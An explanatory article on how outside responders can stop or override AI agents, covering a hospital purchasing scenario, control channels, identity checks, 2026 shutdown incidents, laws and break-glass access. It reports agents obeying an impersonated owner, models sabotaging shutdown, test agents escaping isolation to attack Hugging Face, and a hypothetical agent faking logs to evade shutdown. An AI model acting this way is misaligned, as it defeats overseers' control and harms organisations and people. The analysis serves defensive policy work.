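# Emergency override of AI agents by outside responders, and how to keep attackers out

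## What is emergency override access to an AI agent?

Emergency override access to an AI agent is a temporary power to stop, restrict or direct the agent outside its normal permissions. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and credentials, so it can take actions as well as produce text. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, normally controls it. But if the operator is unavailable, overwhelmed, locked out of its own systems or causing the problem, a responder (a person or body outside the operator) may need to step in.

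A door strong enough to stop a burglar also stops the fire brigade, and a burglar can steal a key left outside for the fire brigade. Both risks are greater with an AI agent. The agent can do a great deal of damage in the minutes it takes a responder to gain access, and anyone who gains access may be able to do everything the agent can.

### An invented example

Suppose a group of six hospitals uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent checks stock levels, answers suppliers' emails, and places, changes and cancels orders. It places the routine orders at 04:00 each day. At 01:40 one night, it starts cancelling orders due that morning, including intravenous fluids and dialysis supplies. The suppliers load their lorries at 05:00, and after that a cancelled order takes two days to replace.

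The hospital group is the agent's operator, and its on-call purchasing manager does not answer the phone. At 02:30 a regional emergency team, which coordinates hospitals in a crisis, hears about the cancellations from a supplier's night desk and asks for control of the agent. The team has no account on the group's computers.

Nobody awake knows why the agent is cancelling. The model may have misread a stock report, or someone may have planted instructions in a supplier's email. The cancellations may also be correct, because a manufacturer has recalled a contaminated batch. Whoever answers the team's call cannot be sure that the caller is from the team.

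### The parts of an agent and the people around it

The agent is built around a model, which turns text into more text. A program runs the model in a loop. It gives the model a description of the situation, reads the output, carries out any action specified in the output, adds the result to the description and starts again. The tools are the functions that the program can call, such as "cancel order". The credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the program use an account or a service, and the host is the machine on which all this runs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, also lists memory and outside data sources as parts of an agent.

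The split between model and program matters to anyone who wants to stop an agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Because the program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it whatever the model produces.

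An agent's control plane is the software that starts, stops, configures and authorises it, separate from the agent's own reasoning. In practice, the two can be poorly separated. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026, *Agents of Chaos*) ran agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and let twenty researchers try to break them. Each agent's operating instructions were in text files that the agent could edit, and some agents had administrator rights on their machines. In a set-up like that, anyone who can persuade the agent to edit a file can change part of the control plane.

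The parties involved with the agent each know different things. The developer trained the model but knows nothing about the hospitals' stock, while the operator knows both the stock and how the agent is set up. Users, here the purchasing staff, give the agent its daily tasks. Affected parties, such as patients and suppliers, bear the results but have no say over the agent. The responder knows about the emergency and perhaps little else. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen existing information gaps between the companies in this chain.

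*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a particular switch, and notes that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The company that owns the host is an easily forgotten example, but at 02:30 it may be the only intervention owner awake.

### What an override can do

An override can carry very different powers. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

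| Power | Use in the hospital case | What an impostor would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | See which orders the agent cancelled, and what it had read just before | Prices, staff messages, perhaps stored keys |
| Pause | Halt further cancellations | A night without ordering |
| Restrict tools | Block "cancel order" but leave "place order" working | A choice of which function fails |
| Revoke credentials | Make the ordering system reject the agent's key | An outage that lasts until the operator issues new keys |
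| Direct actions | Have the agent reinstate the orders | The agent's purchasing power |
| Restore service | Restart the agent with new keys and settings | A say over how the agent behaves from then on |

Even the weakest power needs some care. Agents collect users' prompts, company data and the keys to other services in one place, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that this makes them an attractive target.

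According to *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing agents, stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the work it has started, and could even trigger more. The paper proposes recording every task, schedule and permission that an agent starts or hands on, in a place where the agent cannot alter the record. A shutdown controller then works through the record, cancelling tasks and withdrawing access. Gaps in the record make the shutdown more likely to disrupt unrelated work, and no shutdown reliably reverses what has already happened outside the system, so the hospital's cancelled orders stay cancelled. For this agent, "paused" is a safe state (a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm) for about an hour and a half, because a pause that lasts beyond 04:00 also blocks the routine orders.

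Restricting tools and revoking credentials correspond to what Perez calls soft and hard stops. A soft stop limits what the agent may do, while a hard stop withdraws its identity and all its authorisations. In the legal and technical scheme of *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), cancelling one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, the helper agents that an agent creates for parts of a task. A sub-agent with a credential that doesn't derive from the cancelled one, such as a separate password, would keep working.

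Companies have begun to sell tools that offer these powers at several levels. Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The levels are useful because a broader intervention may do more collateral damage, as Feldgoise and colleagues stress.

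The powers in the table change in kind after the fourth row. Pausing, restricting and revoking only take abilities away from the agent, while directing and restoring put it to work for whoever holds the override. Restoring comes last because the person who restarts an agent chooses its instructions, keys and limits, and those choices outlast the emergency. Lawmakers have also given restoring little attention. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

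### How the command travels

A command can reach an agent in-band, as text that the model reads, such as an email telling the purchasing agent to stop. It can also reach the agent out-of-band, by acting on the control plane without passing through the model, as when a responder suspends the agent's virtual machine.

In-band commands appeal to outside responders because they need no special access. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) examines halts delivered this way, through web pages, tool outputs and other material that an agent reads. Anyone who controls that material can use them, including attackers. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher with no authority over an agent took its owner's display name on the chat service Discord. The agent refused to comply in the channel they had already been using, because the account's fixed user ID had not changed. When the researcher opened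 a new private channel under the same false name, the agent accepted the identity, complied with a shutdown request, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. One agent in the study turned down more than fourteen variations of a message with fake system tags. But several people had tried to pose as the owner before one succeeded, and a single success can be enough to give an attacker control.

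An agent may also ignore an in-band command from its owner. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some 2025 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. The tests were artificial and do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, in-band commands are a poor basis for emergency override because an agent may obey a stranger and ignore its owner.

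Out-of-band control is standard practice in network engineering. The NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) recommends managing network equipment over a separate path, so that a compromised user device cannot interfere with the equipment. The NSA counts both a physically separate network and a virtual tunnel over the same cables as out-of-band, but the tunnel shares more of its weaknesses with ordinary traffic. The text of a US government security control, in Open Security Architecture's *SC-37 Out-of-band Channels*, is therefore too strong as a general rule when it states that a breach of the in-band channel will not affect the out-of-band one. For agents, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a control plane with a separate emergency path for human operators. The keys to that path are never available to the software that runs the agent, so an attacker who gains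 influence over the agent cannot get them from it.

### Who is asking, and what may they do?

Sending the command out-of-band does not settle who may send it, which requires both authentication and authorisation. The US standards institute NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, and authorisation as the right or permission to use a system resource. IEEE's *Authorization* places authentication first, to establish who is making the request, and authorisation second, to determine what that party may do. The regional team could prove its identity and still have no right to interfere with a hospital's purchasing. A thief with a stolen key would pass as an authorised user because the system accepts the false identity.

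The access that a successful request unlocks should follow the principle of least privilege, which NIST's *least privilege* entry describes as restricting access to the minimum necessary for the task. For example, a team that needs to stop cancellations does not need the power to pay invoices. Access should also be limited in time. Standing access is a permission that exists whether or not there is an emergency, so a thief can use it at any time.

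Every access route for responders also enlarges the attack surface, which NIST's *attack surface* entry describes as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical case similar to the hospital one. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. An emergency channel with equally broad access would give an attacker the same privileges without the need to compromise a tool first. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and an emergency key that never expires would remove much of that protection.

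### Three routes in

In the simplest arrangement, the responder has no technical access and instead orders the operator to have its own staff stop the agent. A US bill described by the German broadcaster DW would work this way, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model. An attacker could issue false orders by, for example, taking over the responder's email account, but someone who knows the system would still have to carry them out. That person might question the orders, but might not if the penalty for delay is heavy. The arrangement fails when nobody at the operator answers, as in the hospital case.

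Alternatively, the responder can act through a supervised intermediary. A hosting company, a security firm or a staffed control room holds the credentials, checks the responder's identity, and carries out a limited set of actions under its own supervision. The company that hosts the purchasing agent could suspend it this way at 02:30. An attacker who impersonates the responder can obtain only those limited actions, and the intermediary witnesses them. Taking over the intermediary itself gives an attacker much more access, because it may hold keys for every operator it serves.

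The responder can also hold direct access, with credentials that work on the control plane. This is the fastest route and the only one of the three that works when nobody else is available. But a thief who gets the credentials, or a corrupt member of the responder's own staff, can do everything they permit without having to persuade a second person. A regional team with such credentials for every hospital in its area would be a better target than any single hospital. Proposals for national powers can mix the routes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists authority to mandate emergency shutdowns, which runs through operators, alongside "pre-positioned network segmentation capabilities", meaning equipment already in place to cut networks apart. The second looks closer to direct access, and somebody has to guard it even in years without an emergency.

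### Two ways to be wrong

Whichever route a designer picks, the identity check can fail in two ways. It can refuse a genuine responder, in which case the lorries leave without the dialysis supplies, or it can admit an impostor, who then has some or all of the powers in the table. Better evidence of identity reduces both errors. If the evidence stays the same, a stricter check keeps out more impostors but also refuses more genuine responders.

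A little arithmetic shows why the answer depends on the power requested. Let *p* be the probability that the caller is genuine, *R* the harm from refusing a genuine responder and *A* the harm from admitting an impostor. Admitting the caller does less expected harm than refusing when (1 − *p*)*A* is smaller than *pR*, which is the same as

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If refusing a genuine team's request to pause the agent for an hour would do ten times the harm of granting an impostor's, a caller should get the pause when the chance that they are genuine is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the ratio is reversed for a request to direct the agent's purchases, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. The same evidence of a caller's identity could therefore be enough for a pause but not for control of purchases.

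OpenAI has set this kind of default for its own staff, whose identity is not in question. Axios reported that after an alert about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule leads to some needless pauses but fewer missed emergencies.

The formula does not account for mistakes by genuine responders. If the hospital agent was cancelling orders for a contaminated batch, the real emergency team could cause harm by reinstating them. Nobody at 02:30 will know *p*, *A* or *R* with much precision either. Granting access when *p* is 9% also attracts more impostors, which lowers *p* for the next caller.

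## Who can stop an AI agent today, and on whose order?

The company that runs an AI agent can usually stop it, and so can the companies that supply its model and servers. Few governments have a law written to let them order such a stop. Two stops in the summer of 2026 happened without one. In one, a company under attack fought off hundreds of OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. In the other, Anthropic took two of its Claude models offline after the US government used export controls against it.

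### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for people to download. By Perez's account, the attack on it grew out of an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, for which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills. OpenAI meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents in the test from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. They organised a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke out onto the open internet, where 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the program grading the test worked.

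Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion with help from its own AI agents. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

During those four days, the company with authority over the agents did not know that the agents were the attackers. Hugging Face could throw intruders off its own machines without anyone's permission, but it could not stop the agents from trying to break in elsewhere. A government with the power to order a shutdown would not have known where to send the order.

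The suppliers in the hospital case have the same kind of power as Hugging Face. They can decline to process the purchasing agent's cancellations until someone at the hospital group confirms them, but they can't pause the agent itself. They don't need access to the agent to hold a cancellation, so there is no key for an attacker to steal.

OpenAI has since changed its arrangements. Axios reported that the company is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI system monitoring the reasoning of others. That would remove the wait for a human decision, but it would have helped in July only if the monitoring system had detected what OpenAI's staff took four days to establish.

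### The June directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

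The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages, and full restoration took 19 days. Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the bypass.

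In this case the government asserted the authority and Anthropic had the technical means. The order covered foreigners, but the only way Anthropic could carry it out in time was to cut off access for everyone. Any organisation whose agent depended on Fable 5 therefore lost the model, whatever its agent was doing.

The legal route was also improvised. A week earlier, Executive Order 14409 had given AI security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge or specifying who could halt a deployed model. None of the five took part in the June stop.

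### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

To find out what usually happens beyond these two cases, Perez turned to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by a nonprofit. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents, recording what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled the disagreements under written rules and excluded 187 incidents in which AI had only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (about 80%), nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

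Where a stop did occur, an institution was usually responsible:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a private company, such as the developer | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or other executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez then asked why nobody had stopped the other 972 systems. Somebody could have stopped 340 of them but did not. Stopping the remaining 632 was possible in principle, but by Perez's classification, legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The pattern was reversed for systems that act with little supervision, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

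The figure of 506 depends heavily on how Perez coded deepfakes and similar content. Perez counted them as legal gaps because the law gave victims no effective remedy, although reliable screening for such content doesn't exist either. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez has no agreement figure for the finer split between law and technology. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

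The reversal for autonomous systems is weak evidence about software agents. Of the 30 cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A robot without a sensor that can detect a child needs new engineering, whereas an operator can often halt a software agent by revoking its credentials. The data also end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The data are much stronger evidence for the general finding that companies, regulators and courts stop AI systems far more often than built-in switches do.

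### Who holds each switch?

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise and colleagues, sorts possible interventions into levels, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs up to its software and network connections. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. At the network level, they can block a single internet address or cut the links between many, and at the infrastructure level, they can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

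Who can stop a running agent depends on where it is stopped. Perez lists six places where someone could halt one, who normally controls each, and what a halt there would not affect.

| Where to act | Who usually controls it | What a halt there can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The company that provides the model | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The agent's connections to its tools | The operator | The program may retry or find another tool |
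| The server that runs the agent's program | The operator or a cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The company that provides the model | The program keeps running, with requests to its tools already sent |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls govern who buys chips, and have no effect on chips already running |
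| The electricity | The utility or the data centre | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere |

In the hospital case, the group's own staff control the agent's connection to the ordering system, and they are not answering the phone. The model provider could refuse requests from the group's account, which would prevent new decisions, but any cancellation already in the queue could still go through. A cloud company could suspend the server, but it would not know that the routine orders have to go out at 04:00.

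Feldgoise and colleagues therefore recommend matching the switch to the incident. Someone has to find out where the incident is coming from, choose the least disruptive switch that would stop it, find out who owns that switch and how to reach them, and then check that the stop has worked. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop an attacker who misuses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may take several broader interventions and more coordination among the switches' owners. The regional team could prepare most of these answers in advance for a purchasing agent it knows about, but Hugging Face could not have said even where the attack was coming from.

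### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examined whether US authorities could stop an AI agent by cutting off its electricity, which seems to be the one method that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

The paper sets out six responses of increasing severity, from monitoring to disconnection from the grid. In its main scenario, the earlier responses have failed. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself as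 it goes, so nobody has a complete list of them to revoke. It also gives the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

Officials who wanted to cut the power would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites. The data centre's operator might refuse to help or be out of reach, and a court order would take time. Disconnecting the data centre from the grid might not stop the agent either, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running through grid disconnections in two recent events.

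Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if private companies won't act voluntarily, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop". They also concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

Their scenario is invented, and they chose its details so that the milder measures would fail. Still, they make a good case that these failures could happen together. If an agent falsifies its logs, the monitoring gives no warning, and without one nobody will think to revoke credentials or call the data centre. In a more ordinary emergency, such as the hospital one, cutting the power would be far too broad, because it could take every other customer in the building offline.

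### Laws already on the books

The forty instruments in Perez's survey include laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply while the system is running. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This should bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. A hospital's purchasing agent may well fall outside the "high-risk" category. The button is for the operator's own staff, and no public authority has the power to press it or to order someone else to. Under Article 26, an operator must suspend a high-risk system if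 it has reason to think the system presents a risk, so the decision rests with the organisation that has the most to lose from a stop.

European regulators have powers of their own, but using them takes about as long as a product recall. Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can require an operator to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and can allow up to 15 working days to do so. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has been law since 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

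South Korea's law comes closer to an emergency override by an outsider. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so the law may oblige a company to use a function it never had to build. Giving the power to every agency head also makes impersonation easier, since a company would have to recognise a genuine request from any of them.

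Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension. Perez considers the law's division of responsibilities the most complete of any national instrument in the survey.

In their own policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or withholding development or release under certain conditions. None of these policies commits the company to maintaining the ability to stop a model that is already running, although OpenAI's recent work on shutdown procedures goes further than its written policy.

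### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the federal proposal that comes closest to an operational stop. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with one cosponsor, and the House referred it to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

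The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill would not cover the hospital group, but it might cover the company that provides the group's model.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup.

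The Secretary could issue an order only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction also counts, as does a system hiding its actions from monitoring. So does a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This last kind requires no minimum level of harm, so the hospital agent's cancellations might qualify. If they did, the Secretary could order the model's provider to suspend the hospital group's account, but the regional team would have to get the three officials to confer before the lorries load at 05:00.

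The definition fits the two cases of 2026 badly. It excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion ended when the agents reached the open internet. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the drafters probably did not have it in mind. The June directive probably would not have met the definition either, because a demonstrated way around a filter is not in itself conduct by the AI system.

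A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (the data recorded automatically as it runs), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. It would have to do all this "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. The Secretary would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress. The preservation duty is valuable because investigators need to know what the system was doing, and Perez found no such duty in any other American proposal.

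The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect while the request was pending. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that disobeyed the order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The bill has no procedure for lifting an order once the danger has passed.

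It also has no clause on how a company should verify that an order is genuine. It does not specify who in the department may send one, by what channel, or whom the company should call to check it. Nor does it require companies to protect the shutdown capability against thieves or corrupt employees. The closest provision exempts nonpublic information that companies submit to the Secretary from freedom-of-information laws, which might keep technical details from attackers. The Secretary could address authentication in the rule on shutdown capability or in the standards that the department would publish within 180 days, but those standards would be voluntary.

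A company that took an hour to verify an order would probably not be fined, given the hearing and the loose deadline, but staff under pressure may still fear a fine. The duty to confirm would be an accidental safeguard, because a company that reported to the real department would soon learn that the department had sent no order, although the system would already be down by then.

### California tries again

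California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of a bill known as SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Newsom returned to the idea. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to assess several possible changes to state law, including a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. Independent organisations would verify on an ongoing basis that the switch worked. The order did not call for a test of whether an unauthorised person could use the switch, which could be possible even if the switch worked as intended.

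The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state would have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

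Faster reports would help, but California can do little in response to the ones it already collects. Under SB 53, a 2025 state law, developers report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. As Perez points out, the law doesn't specify what the office should do with a report or ensure that it has the legal power or technical skill to step in.

Making refusal the trigger is a sensible limit on government power, but it would not cover every emergency. In July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were attacking anyone, so it had not refused to stop them. An operator who is asleep hasn't refused either, so the state would need a rule for treating silence as refusal.

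These recommendations currently have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Newsom has asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

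### Should governments have this power?

Supporters of government shutdown powers point to the companies' conflict of interest. Stopping an agent loses the developer money and customers, yet under most current rules the developer or operator decides whether the danger justifies a stop. The Office of Ted Lieu's opinion article *AI models are escaping their cages* argues that new laws can hold AI companies accountable to the people who use their products without preventing innovation. Anthropic contested the June directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

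Aviation shows that such a power can work. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, on preliminary evidence. Perez recounts that the US regulator lifted its order in November 2020, once it had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. But aviation regulators know where the aircraft are, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

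Opponents of kill switches doubt both the danger and the remedy. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the push for kill switches to science fiction scenarios in which a rogue AI attacks critical infrastructure and locks its controllers out of its own servers. The article appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. The agents had not locked anyone out, but after July it is hard to dismiss the whole concern as fiction.

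A better objection is that the order may be a bad one. In June the government took two products away from every user without publishing its reasons. An order can also do damage that outlasts it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the halt as too broad, and the government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

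Outsiders can also cause harm by stopping the right machine without knowing what depends on it. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec when its locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off the fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. Nobody realised that the engine had been supplying the air brakes, and that the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people. Everyone who attended had a legitimate reason to be there, so an identity check would not have prevented the disaster.

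These objections support a narrow power rather than none. A government that can order a company to suspend one account, on published grounds and with a procedure for restoring service, can do less damage than one that has to improvise with export controls. But once a government has the legal power to give such orders, impostors can try to forge them. If a large developer accepted one forged shutdown order, every agent that depended on its models could stop at once.

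## How does break-glass access work?

Break-glass access is a way, set up in advance, to bypass normal access rules in an emergency. Using it raises an alert and leaves a record. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, which anyone can break, though not quietly. Hospitals and companies have used break-glass access in their computer systems for about twenty years, mostly for their own staff.

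### One use from start to finish

Suppose the hospital group had given its night staff break-glass access to its purchasing agent. At 02:35 a duty pharmacist at one of the six hospitals learns that the agent has cancelled the morning's dialysis supplies and tries to pause the agent. The control plane blocks the request because only purchasing managers have that permission. But the screen shows an override option, with a warning that managers will review any use of it.

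The pharmacist declares an emergency by choosing "patient supplies at risk" from a list and typing a reason, "Dialysis fluid for 07:00 cancelled, purchasing manager not answering." The system then requires the pharmacist to touch their security key, in case someone else is using the logged-in computer. It issues a permission, valid for 60 minutes, that lets the pharmacist pause only this agent and not direct it. The system alerts the purchasing manager, the manager's deputy and the security team, and records the override in a log that the pharmacist cannot edit.

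The permission expires at 03:35. In the morning the purchasing manager compares the log with the stated reason and decides whether the override was justified. If pharmacists keep needing the same override, the group should probably change its normal rules.

Expiry is harder to handle for an agent than for a medical record. Someone whose permission to read a record runs out can no longer read it, but an agent stays paused after the permission to pause it runs out, and could miss the 04:00 orders. The hospital group therefore needs separate time limits for the pharmacist's permission and for the pause.

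The regional emergency team could not have done any of this. Most break-glass systems rely on the user having an account, a job role and an employer who can impose discipline, as the pharmacist does.

### The formal models

Povey pointed out in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999) that security systems rarely account for the risk of refusing access. In his example, an employee with a deadline arrives early and finds that someone has changed the printer settings. The employee knows how to fix them but lacks permission, and the administrator can't be found.

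Povey divided actions into three kinds: legitimate actions, which the rules allow; dangerous actions, which the rules forbid; and questionable actions, which may be reasonable but exceed the user's normal privileges. Most systems refuse questionable actions, but an "optimistic" system allows them, and an administrator checks them afterwards and reverses any that were unjustified.

This works only if someone can reverse the action, so Povey made that a condition of access. Before users may run a procedure optimistically, someone must certify a second procedure that returns the data to a valid state. Each use must also record what it did and how to undo it in an append-only log. Povey built a Unix prototype that could roll back changes to files.

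Povey thought the approach unsuitable for financial systems, because of the risk of fraud, but promising for health care, where time is short. Even in health care, some misuse can't be undone, since a snooper who has read a medical record still knows what it says. Povey's scheme suits a short pause of the purchasing agent quite well, since the operator can restart it. It doesn't suit letting a stranger direct the agent's purchases, because a supplier may have shipped the goods before anyone tries to cancel the order.

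*How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) added overrides to role-based access control (RBAC), which assigns permissions to job roles instead of individuals. Standard RBAC either grants or denies a request. The paper's model, BTG-RBAC, can also refuse access but tell the user that breaking the glass is possible. The researchers were introducing it at a Portuguese hospital, where the law restricted genetic information to a small group of staff.

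Dilli's *Break the Glass policies* quotes a message in which Chadwick described the details to the committee behind XACML, a standard language for access rules. The application warns users that they will be accountable, and nearly half the doctors in the hospital trials turned back at that point. If a user continues, the override triggers obligations, which are actions that must accompany the access, such as writing an audit record, emailing the user's manager and resetting the glass after 30 minutes. Chadwick asked the committee to add the third answer to the standard, arguing that it would make overrides easy to build into any application. Other members doubted that the standard needed it, and one had already demonstrated an emergency override in which a user who was refused asked again with a special permission.

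In BTG-RBAC, after one doctor breaks the glass, colleagues in the same role can use the emergency access without any obligations until the glass is reset. Ferreira and Lenzini (2016), in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation*, thought this invited abuse, and their version makes each user break the glass separately. The change also helps against attackers, who could otherwise wait for a genuine emergency and use the access a doctor had opened.

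Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, replaced the single pane with a set of emergency levels. Their model, Generic Break Glass, treats each level as an access policy more permissive than the regular one. Write *p* ⊑ *q* if policy *q* allows everything that policy *p* allows. If *r* is the regular policy, the emergency levels are

*L* = { *p* : *r* ⊑ *p* and *p* ≠ *r* }.

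A separate policy determines who may activate an emergency level. The software checks each request against the regular policy first and then against the active emergency levels, starting with those closest to the regular policy. The first policy that allows the request also sets the obligations. If none allows it, the software refuses the request. In Brucker and Petritsch's example, the regular policy lets only the owner of a medical record access it. A low emergency level lets every user read the record if the user confirms the override and the system keeps a detailed log.

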